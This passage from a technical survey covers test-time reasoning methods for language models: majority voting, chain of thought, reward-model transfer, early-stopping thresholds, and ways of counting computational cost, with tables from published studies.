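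One possible remedy is to poll different models, whose mistakes might differ. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much this can reduce errors in accept-or-reject decisions. In its basic model, each agent's judgement combines a factor common to all agents with independent noise. If each agent has accuracy *p*, polling unlimited voters changes the error rate from 1 − *p* to Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation due to the common factor. For agents that are right 80% of the time, the correlations measured between open models from different families imply that the error rate would fall from 20% to between 4% and 18%, depending on the pair of models.

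*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests this directly on 15 models. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. That inference is weak for the same reason as on StrategyQA. If each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

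Comparing the vote with the best model is also a demanding test, because weaker models' answers count equally. The vote could lose to the best model and still beat a typical one. But if the errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would have been right about 99% of the time, so shared mistakes clearly lowered the vote's accuracy a lot.

### Where a chain of thought helps

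The broadest evidence on differences between tasks concerns chain of thought rather than voting. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

| Type of task | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
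| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
| All other types together | 0.7 points |

Published results can be biased towards methods that worked, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but were close to zero on most tests of commonsense, reading and language. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. Adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference to which tasks benefited.

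StrategyQA was one of the exceptions. Chain of thought produced a gain on it for 10 of the 14 models that was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Sprague and colleagues point out that StrategyQA's creators designed it for methods that break a question into steps.

They also tested where the benefit comes from by separating the plan for solving a problem from the calculations that carry it out. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on maths and logic problems. Most of it came from working through the steps in writing, and a conventional program given the same plan usually did better still. This may explain why gains are smaller on implicit questions. Comparing two citizenship rules takes almost no calculation, and the hard part is thinking to compare them.

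These results are now mostly of historical interest as a guide to prompting, because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Sprague and colleagues also didn't control for benchmark questions in the training data. They calculated their gain by comparing two prompts that use different amounts of computation, so it doesn't measure how much a vote adds when the model already uses a chain of thought.

### Questions about images

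A more recent study lets us separate the two gains. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested nine methods with 13 models that accept images, on six benchmarks. The table shows some of their results for WeMath, a set of maths problems with pictures, and RealWorldQA, which tests spatial perception.

| Model | WeMath, direct | WeMath, one chain | WeMath, vote | RealWorldQA, direct | RealWorldQA, one chain | RealWorldQA, vote |
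|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.5% | 55.9% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.0% | 79.4% | 80.4% | 77.3% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.0% | 73.1% | 74.7% | 69.7% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

Sammani and colleagues conclude that extra computation often makes models worse at perception. Chain of thought did lower accuracy on RealWorldQA with six of the seven Qwen models they tested. But whether voting over several chains helps depends on the baseline. Voting beat a single chain with all seven models, though by less than a point with two of them, and it beat the direct answer with four. It recovered some or all of the accuracy that chain of thought had lost, much as it did for PaLM on e-SNLI and RTE.

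Having the model revise its own answer reduced accuracy much more, to 49.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on RealWorldQA. Limiting the output to 300 tokens recovered about half of that loss. On WeMath, the same limit lowered accuracy by 11 points when Qwen3-VL-4B used a single chain of thought.

Sammani and colleagues suggest that models use the image less as a reasoning chain gets longer. The models attended to the image most near the start of the chain, and removing it from memory after about 200 tokens had almost no effect on accuracy. The losses on perception were smaller with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, but did not disappear.

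### Questions that depend on knowledge

Reasoning can connect facts, but it can't supply one that the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this with 14 reasoning models, without web search, on two benchmarks. Each SimpleQA question asks for one obscure fact, such as who received a particular award in 2010. FRAMES questions require combining several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

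A little reasoning often helped. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on FRAMES from 8.3% to 17.0% but lowered its score on SimpleQA from 3.8% to 3.3%. GPT-5 improved on both, from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES and from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA. Part of its gain on FRAMES came from answering more questions, since it declined 75% of them with minimal reasoning and only about 20% with more.

Further reasoning did little to improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy almost didn't change. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.

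Zhao and colleagues also tried majority voting with five of the models. Going from one sample to 15 left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by four points on SimpleQA, the clearest improvement. But the share of wrong answers fell for every model, by about eight points for GPT-5 mini. In most of these cases the vote replaced a wrong answer with a refusal, probably because wrong guesses differ from each other, while every "I don't know" counts as the same answer. Accuracy doesn't measure this benefit, which could matter a lot to someone who would rather have no answer than a false one.

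Test-time methods also have a theoretical limit, because no way of sampling or combining a model's outputs can add information about the correct answer that the model lacks. Zhao and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model has no information about which is correct, the bound is 1 − ln 2/ln *m*. This is 90% for 1,000 possible answers but zero for two, so the bound doesn't limit accuracy on a yes/no benchmark like StrategyQA.

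More computation can improve accuracy when a model can look up new information. On 200 difficult research questions, it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model had a search tool. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left the model's accuracy unchanged and raised its share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

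A model that declines fewer questions can get more of them right and more of them wrong, so more wrong answers don't necessarily mean lower accuracy. But accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports such losses on tasks built to provoke them, including counting problems with distracting details. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks with longer reasoning. These tests can't show how common the losses are in ordinary use.

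Training can matter as much as the task. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning sharply lowered the accuracy of a model that answers questions about sound. After the model was trained with rewards for the quality of its reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1% at only 35 to 40 tokens.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that the relationship between chain length and accuracy differed between text models. On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's shorter chains were right 61% of the time and its longer ones 48%, while Qwen3-32B's shorter chains were right 22% of the time and its longer ones 45%. These are correlations, and a model may write more when it is already having difficulty, so cutting R1's chains short wouldn't necessarily make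 it more accurate.

That study mainly compared methods, testing a majority vote over eight answers, keeping only the shortest answers, keeping only the longest, and beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. It used eight open models and four datasets. In the detailed results, the majority vote is best or tied for best in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, and in the other seven the best method leads by only one to three questions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best throughout, but these results better fit their practical advice, which is to use a large majority vote for every type of model when computation is plentiful.

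The four datasets also cover few kinds of task. Three are recent AIME papers, with 60 maths problems between them, and the fourth is GPQA Diamond, so the results establish little about commonsense, perception or recall of facts. The results also omit the accuracy of a single ordinary answer, so readers can compare the methods with each other but can't tell how much any of them improved accuracy.

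### Comparing gains between studies

Test-time reasoning methods repeatedly improve results on maths across models, with and without images. They help little or not at all on questions about single facts, unless the model can look something up. On tasks between these extremes, the size of the gain depends so much on experimental design that figures from different studies are hard to compare.

Li and colleagues found that voting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on StrategyQA by about eight points, while the newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested gained between zero and four points on SimpleQA. The difference could come from the models, since the newer ones already reason before each answer, or from the questions, which have two possible answers on StrategyQA and thousands on SimpleQA. Zhao and colleagues also used up to 15 samples instead of 40 and instructed most of their models to decline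 when unsure. The two results don't show which of these differences mattered.

Comparisons within one experiment avoid much of this problem. The tests on Fermi, QuaRTz and StrategyQA used the same model and number of chains, as did the image tests for each model. They show that the same voting method can help on one dataset and have no effect on another, but they can't isolate the cause, because the datasets differ in answer format and difficulty as well as subject. Testing the same questions in yes/no and open form, each with and without the necessary facts, would come closer to isolating it.

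## Whether trained scorers and tuned thresholds transfer

A trained scorer or tuned threshold is fitted to earlier questions, so it can be wrong for new ones even if the model reasons as well as before. A plain vote has no fitted parts, so if its accuracy changes on a new dataset, the cause must be the model's answers or how the parser reads them.

On a new benchmark or with a new prompting style, a score may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. Or it may rank them just as well, but all the scores may have shifted up or down together, leaving the threshold in the wrong place. A few labelled examples are often enough to reset the threshold, but a scorer that no longer ranks answers correctly needs to be retrained or replaced.

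### A threshold on reasoning length

Suppose a stopping rule accepts an answer only if its reasoning has at least 100 words, because thorough answers were more often right in the tuning data. It stops after five accepted answers and takes a majority vote among them. The model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time. Under the tuning prompt, 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones reach 100 words. The rule accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, of all answers, and about 82% of the accepted ones are right.

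A user then switches to a least-to-most prompt. The model now also writes out sub-questions, so every answer gets longer and exceeds 100 words.

| Prompt and minimum length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average samples | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning prompt, 100 words | 90% | 30% | 7.6 | 95.5% |
| Least-to-most, 100 words | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 68.3% |
| Least-to-most, 160 words, ranking kept | 90% | 30% | 7.6 | 95.5% |
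| Least-to-most, 160 words, ranking lost | 66% | 66% | 7.6 | 68.3% |

If the prompt adds 60 words to every answer, length still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and raising the minimum to 160 words restores the old accuracy. But the added length might instead depend on how many sub-questions the model writes, making right and wrong answers equally long. A higher minimum would then reject answers regardless of whether they were right, and the extra samples would be wasted.

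With the old minimum, the two failures look identical. The sample count falls from 7.6 to 5.0, so a researcher who looked only at savings would report a success. RASC's average of 5.0 samples under its least-to-most prompt fits this pattern, although its accuracy there matched the full vote. With a rule that favored short answers, few answers would pass, sampling would run to its limit of 40, and the saving would disappear.

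Some methods avoid the threshold problem because they use only the order of the scores. Hariri and colleagues point out that rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answer scores highest, but it may change the result of a vote weighted by raw scores.

### Measuring the ranking

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

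A good AUC on new data doesn't show that an old threshold still works. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every score leaves the AUC at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 would now reject all four answers.

Hariri and colleagues measured how well Qwen3.6, used as a verifier, ranks different models' solutions to competition maths problems. Qwen3.6 graded each solution's understanding of the problem, reasoning and conclusion without seeing the correct answer, and the score is the average of the three grades. The AUC was 0.876 on solutions from OpenAI's gpt-oss but only 0.744 on solutions from Qwen3.6 itself. The overall AUC of 0.871 is close to the gpt-oss figure because six of the seven sets of solutions came from gpt-oss.

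One explanation is that a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. But many of the gpt-oss solutions were written at low reasoning effort, and their errors may be easier to spot. The AUC also compares answers to different questions, so a verifier can do well by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. When the verifier picked one of 80 solutions, it missed an available correct answer on 8% of the questions with Qwen's solutions and on 12% to 16% with gpt-oss's, depending on the effort setting, so the lower AUC did not lead to more missed answers.

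A trained scorer can lose almost all of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones when the data is unfamiliar. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested models that judge translations of ordinary language into formal logic. A scorer trained on overall correctness had an AUC of 0.762 on familiar data but only 0.509 to 0.577 on six unseen formal styles, so no threshold could have made it useful there. A scorer trained on individual steps had a similar AUC on familiar data, 0.756, but ranged from 0.559 to 0.797 on the new styles, a difference that the familiar-data results didn't predict. The paper's own method ranged from 0.642 to 0.964. The wrong translations in the public test sets were artificial alterations of correct ones, so real mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

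### Reward models against a plain vote

A reward model is a trained model that scores solutions. Best-of-N selection uses it to score N solutions to a question and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects this choice, so a loss of accuracy means that the reward model ranked the solutions poorly.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of transfer in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained two reward models based on GPT-4 to score solutions to MATH problems. The outcome model learned from whether the final answer was right, and the process model learned from human labels on each step. They tested out-of-distribution performance on recent US school exams (AP) and maths competitions (AMC), published after GPT-4's pre-training data was collected. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

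| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process model answers about 27 more questions correctly than the vote, which is too many to attribute to chance, however often the two methods disagreed. The outcome model leads the vote by only about six questions overall. It gained about 14 on the AMC problems, which resemble those in MATH, and lost about nine on the AP exams. Each AP exam has 45 to 60 questions, so the separate losses are uncertain, but the overall scores in the bottom row don't show them.

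For a trained scorer, solutions from a new language model can be as big a change as questions on a new subject. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compared six process reward models on MATH-500, using 64 solutions per question from each of three language models.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One answer | Vote over 64 | Range of the six scorers | Scorers that beat the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
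| Weakest 7B model | under 10% | 22.8% | 17.2% to 35.4% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 57.4% to 67.8% | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.8% | 70.6% | 68.4% to 71.4% | 1 |

The best scorer, which is the paper's own, gains 12.6 points over the vote with the weakest model but only 0.8 points, or four questions, with Qwen. Testing only the weakest model would therefore suggest that trained scorers are well worth using. Part of the difference may be that the vote is already strong with Qwen and leaves less to gain, but that can't explain why the other five scorers did worse than the vote with that model. The comparison also favors the scorers, because they use extra computation to read the 64 solutions.

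The number of samples matters too. With eight solutions from Qwen, one of the losing scorers beat the vote, 70.4% to 67.8%. With more solutions, a scorer has more chances to overrate a wrong one and pick it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar reversal in methods that use a scorer to discard unfinished solutions. These methods beat repeated sampling when there were few samples and did worse when there were many, and the problem was worse on out-of-distribution questions. Discarding unfinished solutions is riskier than choosing among finished ones, because no later step can recover a good solution once its beginning has been discarded.

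*VersaPRM* (2025) tested six maths-trained process reward models on subjects outside maths. It took 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and drew 128 solutions to each question from Llama-3.1-8B. The majority vote and the scorers could use the same solutions, so luck in sampling can't explain any difference between them. But accuracy on 150 questions has a standard error of up to four points, so a gain of two or three points in one subject means little by itself. *ContextPRM* (2025) trained scorers on one subject at a time and tested them on others, also with a majority vote as the baseline. It reports consistent gains outside maths for a scorer that judges whether each step follows from the context, and describes limited transfer between subjects as a weakness of earlier process reward models.

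An untrained method may do better than either kind of scorer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models beat both trained verifiers and self-consistency, with the largest gain over self-consistency, 20 points, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Having a single model score its own solutions added almost nothing to self-consistency, and did worse than self-consistency on OlympiadBench. This fits the low AUC that Hariri and colleagues found when Qwen scored its own work. Voting across models requires no scorer to transfer, but it needs several good models and can fail when they share mistakes, as they did on Colombian law.

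### Stopping thresholds on new questions

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with rules that stop a single chain of thought. The rules are meant to save computation by detecting questions that lack the information needed to answer them. A false stop is when a rule interrupts the reasoning on an answerable question.

The researchers calibrated each rule on reasoning chains for 200 answerable GSM8K questions, aiming for at most 5% false stops. The simplest rule sorts these chains from shortest to longest and stops any new chain that grows longer than the 191st. If a new chain comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order, so its chance of exceeding the 191st calibration chain is at most 10/201, or just under 5%.

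Maxwise, one of the paper's own rules, applies the same idea to phrases such as "missing information" and "cannot determine". Every 250 tokens, it calculates the frequency of these phrases so far, and calibration uses the highest value in each chain instead of the chain's length. DEER and the entropy rule use the same calibration with other signals. DEER uses the model's confidence in a trial answer, and the entropy rule uses how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible answers. Renewal, the other of the paper's own rules, compares the number of phrases so far with the number expected from their usual spacing.

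The researchers then applied the rules unchanged to other datasets. GSM-MC consists of GSM8K problems, UMWP of other elementary word problems, MiP of problems from MATH-500, and HLE of non-maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Chains were about as long on GSM-MC as in the calibration data, shorter on UMWP, and much longer on MiP and the MMLU maths questions. The table shows the rates of false stops, averaged over 12 reasoning models.

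| Rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% | 42.4% | 23.7% |
| DEER | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% | – | – |
| Entropy | 4.8% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Renewal | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Maxwise | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.0% |

All five rules are close to the target on GSM-MC, where the questions match the calibration data. On other benchmarks, the length rule is sometimes above the target and sometimes below it. It stops few questions on UMWP, including only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones.

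The length rule also shows both kinds of failure. On MiP, it stopped 61.5% of the unanswerable questions, three times its rate on answerable ones, so length was still informative and a higher threshold would have helped. On GPQA, it stopped only 32.1% of the unanswerable versions but 42.4% of the complete questions, so length at that threshold was a misleading sign of unanswerability. Some of the supposedly unanswerable GPQA questions were answerable, but the pattern persisted in a sample of 50 even without the seven that GPT-5.4 Pro judged answerable.

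DEER, entropy and Maxwise use the same calibration procedure, so the difference in their false stops comes from the signal. Maxwise kept its false stops low on every dataset, even though its phrases also came from GSM8K. However, a rule can keep to its target error rate on new data by stopping less often, and Maxwise caught 70.9% of the unanswerable questions on GSM-MC but only about 32% on GPQA and HLE.

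Xie and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for each of four models. On held-out GSM8K data, the probes had AUCs between 0.989 and 0.9995. With thresholds set for 5% false stops, the false-stop rate was 3% to 7% on GSM-MC, but 31% to 40% on MiP and 31% to 44% on the MMLU questions. The probes still stopped at least 86% of the unanswerable questions in both MiP and MMLU. They had therefore probably kept much of their ability to rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones, but gave both kinds higher scores. AUCs on the new datasets would show how much of that ranking ability remained.

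Confidence scores can have the same problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When the languages of the questions changed, the method's main version had a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. Another version, which adjusts those probabilities, worked well on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when it was fitted to one maths dataset and applied to another.

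### Stopping without calibration data

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) avoids a fixed threshold on the signal. After each paragraph of reasoning, the method prompts the model for a provisional answer and measures how long that answer has stayed the same. It compares this signal with its own slow-moving average and stops the reasoning once enough evidence of a rise has built up. If a new dataset shifts the whole signal by a constant, the difference from the average hardly changes.

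The comparison between the new rule and Conformal Thinking, an existing method that calibrates its threshold on 50 labelled problems, covered three models and four maths benchmarks. When calibrated on Qwen3-8B and AIME problems and then applied elsewhere, Conformal Thinking lost substantial accuracy for the same number of tokens. Even with matching calibration data, it was slightly less accurate than the new rule. With the same signal and a budget of 60% of the usual tokens, and stopping only to give an answer, it reached 61.4% accuracy, against 63.7% for the new rule.

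However, the new rule's advantage depends on the signal. When the signal measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, the calibrated method led 59.5% to 50.8%. The new rule's guarantee also covers only how often it stops when the signal isn't really rising, not how often the answer is wrong.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a fitted method does badly on new data, the AUC on that data shows whether the score still ranks answers. The AUC should be calculated separately for each dataset and generator, since a pooled figure can hide a failure, as the verifier result for Qwen shows. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem with thresholds, where combined transfer figures looked harmless even though confidence was still wrong in two of the combinations tested. *SIEVES* (2026), which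 scores answers to questions about images, tests ranking and thresholds separately. It sets one threshold on 3,695 held-out examples and applies it unchanged to five new datasets. It concludes that the scores transfer in many settings, but this doesn't guarantee control of the error rate.

If the scorer still ranks answers well, refitting the threshold on a small labelled sample should restore most of the performance. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that refitting can restore their method's guarantees after a change of prompt. The method lets a model answer only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, set to keep the error rate within a limit. But a model can stay within that limit by answering very few questions. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B declined every question.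 Researchers who refit a threshold should therefore check the share of questions answered as well as the error rate. If the scorer ranks answers badly, the new threshold can keep errors down only by rejecting many right answers too.

Refitting the threshold requires enough examples. With the calibration method of Xie and colleagues and a 5% target for false stops, fewer than 19 examples produce a rule that never stops. With 50 examples, the false-stop rate averages about 4% over many refits, but in about one refit in forty the true rate is above 11%. With the 200 examples they used, about one refit in forty has a true rate above about 8%. The examples used for refitting can't count towards the test result, because the threshold has already been adjusted to them.

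Running an untrained rule on the same new questions, such as a plain vote with the same average computation, shows whether the trained scorer or tuned threshold caused the loss. If the vote also loses its gain, the model's answers have probably changed in a way that no threshold can repair. If only the fitted method loses accuracy, its scorer or threshold is the likely cause.

The untrained rule is an imperfect control because it can itself fail on hard problems. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) tested a rule that stops a chain of reasoning once the model has given the same provisional answer several times in a row. With QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the rule raised accuracy on simple factual questions from 41.6% to 43.0% and used 45% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 59%, while a trained rule with a tuned threshold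 scored 93%. On hard problems, a model can repeat a wrong provisional answer long before it finds the right one. A trained rule could therefore beat this control on MATH-500 and still lose much of the model's accuracy, so the comparison also needs the model's score without early stopping.

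## What sample counts measure and what they leave out

To use a plain vote with the same average computation as a control, researchers need a way to measure computation. Most papers on early stopping count samples, meaning complete answers drawn from the model. Sample counts work well for comparing two stopping rules on one model with one prompt, but badly when a prompt changes answer length, a method also has to score the answers, or the user mainly cares about how long the answer takes.

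### Tokens, calls and money

Token counts measure a model's work more directly than sample counts do. The model reads input tokens, which include the prompt and any earlier answers that a method feeds back to it, and writes generated tokens. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, give the price of a question as α₁*n*ᵢ + α₂*n*ₒ, where *n*ᵢ and *n*ₒ are the numbers of input and generated tokens and α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token of each type. If one request returns several answers to the same prompt, the user pays for the input once.

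Counting calls to the model is simpler but easier to game. Wang, Jain and colleagues built a strategy meant to produce four answers per call, or 60 answers in 15 calls. On MATH it seemed to beat self-consistency when both used the same number of calls, but it never did when both used the same number of tokens.

A sample count omits the computation used for scoring. A verifier that grades 40 answers one at a time needs 40 more calls, and a method that compares every pair of answers needs 780 comparisons. Hariri and colleagues therefore include generation, scoring, the stopping rule and the final choice in a method's total computation. They recommend reporting waiting time separately, because the times of overlapping stages can't simply be added.

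How computation is counted can affect whether a method looks worthwhile. Wang, Jain and colleagues tested a vote in which the model judged each of its own answers with a yes or no, and more confident answers counted for more. Each judgement requires generating only a few tokens, but the model has to process the question and answer again. With a cache that made this reprocessing unnecessary, the vote beat an ordinary one on GSM8K and MATH at equal token budgets but fell behind on three other datasets. Without the cache, the judging added considerable computation.

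### Half the samples for the same money

Suppose a stopping rule draws ten answers per question with a zero-shot prompt and five with a least-to-most prompt. The least-to-most answers are longer because the model also writes out the sub-questions, and the prompt is longer because it contains a worked example. The figures below are invented and assume that generated tokens cost four times as much as input tokens.

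| | Zero-shot | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn | 10 | 5 |
| Tokens per answer | 150 | 280 |
| Generated tokens | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| Input tokens per request | 60 | 260 |
| Total input tokens | 600 | 1,300 |
| Price, in units of one input token | 6,600 | 6,900 |

With the least-to-most prompt, the number of samples falls by half, but generated tokens fall by only 7% and the price rises by 5%. If the user paid for the prompt only once per question, the least-to-most prompt would be about 3% cheaper. But deciding after each answer whether to draw another requires separate requests, so the user gets this discount only if the provider caches prompts.

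The same problem affects the prompt test by Wan and colleagues. Adaptive-Consistency drew 7.0 answers with the least-to-most prompt and 8.8 with the zero-shot prompt. If the least-to-most answers were more than 26% longer, the model generated more text in total with that prompt, despite producing fewer answers. The published results don't include answer lengths.

The percentage of samples saved can also differ from the percentage of tokens saved under a single prompt, because stopping rules save most of their samples on easy questions, where answers tend to be short. For example, if answers to an easy question take 100 tokens each and answers to a hard one take 500, a vote over 40 answers to each question generates 24,000 tokens. A rule that stops after five answers on the easy question and draws all 40 on the hard one saves 44% of the samples but only 15% of the tokens.

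### RASC's timings

Wan and colleagues also report how long each method took per question with GPT-4.

| Method | Generating answers | Other processing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote over 40 | 398.9 s | 0.00 s | 398.9 s |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 67.8 s | 0.04 s | 67.9 s |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 54.9 s | 0.06 s | 55.0 s |
| RASC | 45.1 s | 2.05 s | 47.2 s |

RASC takes 88% less time than the full vote but only 14% less than Adaptive-Consistency. The second figure is more useful to someone choosing between stopping rules.

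These timings add little to the sample counts. For all three stopping rules, the generation time is ten seconds times the method's average number of samples across the three kinds of question. The full vote's 398.9 seconds is also almost exactly ten seconds for each of its 40 samples. In a similar table for Llama 2, the figure is 14 seconds per sample. The timings therefore can't show whether some methods drew longer answers than others.

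Sample counts leave out processing time, however. With GPT-4, RASC draws about one fewer answer than Adaptive-Consistency, which saves 9.8 seconds, but it then uses two of those seconds to compute features and scores. If the model took less than about two seconds per answer and the processing time stayed the same, RASC would be slower. With Llama 2, RASC draws about nine fewer answers than Adaptive-Consistency and takes 48% less total time.

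Wan and colleagues expect the shorter times to reduce costs where providers charge by usage time. Under the per-token pricing that Wang, Jain and colleagues describe, the cost depends on the length of the prompts and answers, not on how long the model takes to answer.

### Waiting for answers drawn in parallel

The 40 answers took 399 seconds in total, which implies that the model wrote them one after another. But the answers in a plain vote don't depend on each other, so a server with enough capacity can generate all 40 at once. The user then waits only for the slowest answer. If that took 20 seconds, the full vote would be faster than Adaptive-Consistency, which needs 55 seconds because it checks after each answer whether to request another. *MARS* (2026) also argues that rules of this kind can't shorten the wait compared with generating all the samples at once.

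Parallel sampling adds time because the answers share the same hardware. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) estimates that eight parallel samples often take as long as two or three drawn in sequence. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that parallel sampling takes longer than generating one answer, and that running a reward model on the results adds more delay.

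*Seer Self-Consistency* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both tokens and waiting time on a system that samples in parallel. The table shows its results for a 7B reasoning model on MATH-500, where a single answer was right 90.0% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote over 8 | 93.9% | 29,800 | 8.4 s |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 93.8% | 19,400 | 12.4 s |
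| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 93.6% | 22,200 | 13.9 s |
| SeerSC | 93.0% | 17,700 | 5.3 s |

Adaptive-Consistency generated 35% fewer tokens than the full vote but took 48% longer. It was faster in a few tests with long answers. With an 8B model on AIME 2024, for instance, it took 361 seconds and the full vote took 376, presumably because generating 32 long answers kept the hardware busy.

SeerSC, Ji and colleagues' method, avoids the wait by choosing the number of samples in advance. It first has the model give 64 quick answers without any reasoning and measures how much they disagree. Based on the result, it draws one, four or eight full answers, all at once. It was the fastest method on MATH-500, but it lost 0.9 points of accuracy, about a quarter of what the full vote gained over a single answer.

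### Gain per sample

Wan and colleagues also divide the gain in accuracy over a single answer by the number of extra samples. The table shows this ratio for GPT-4 on maths, with two hypothetical methods added.

| Method | Answers drawn | Gain in points | Gain per extra answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote | 40 | 5.4 | 0.14 |
| RASC | 4.59 | 5.4 | 1.50 |
| Invented method A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Invented method B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

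Method A always draws one extra answer and gains almost nothing, yet its ratio is twice that of the full vote. Method B draws a second answer on one question in ten and has a higher ratio than RASC, even though it misses nearly all of the available accuracy gain. The first few extra samples usually help the most, so the ratio tends to be higher for methods that stop after very few.

In Wan and colleagues' own results, too, the method with the better ratio gained less accuracy. On symbolic questions with Vicuna-13B, Adaptive-Consistency gained 7.8 points over a single answer and drew 25.8 answers, while RASC gained 3.8 points and drew 8.7. RASC therefore gained more per additional answer, 0.49 points against 0.31. A user who wants the most accurate answers from a reasonable number of samples might well prefer Adaptive-Consistency. Reporting accuracy and the number of answers separately leaves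 that choice to the user.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

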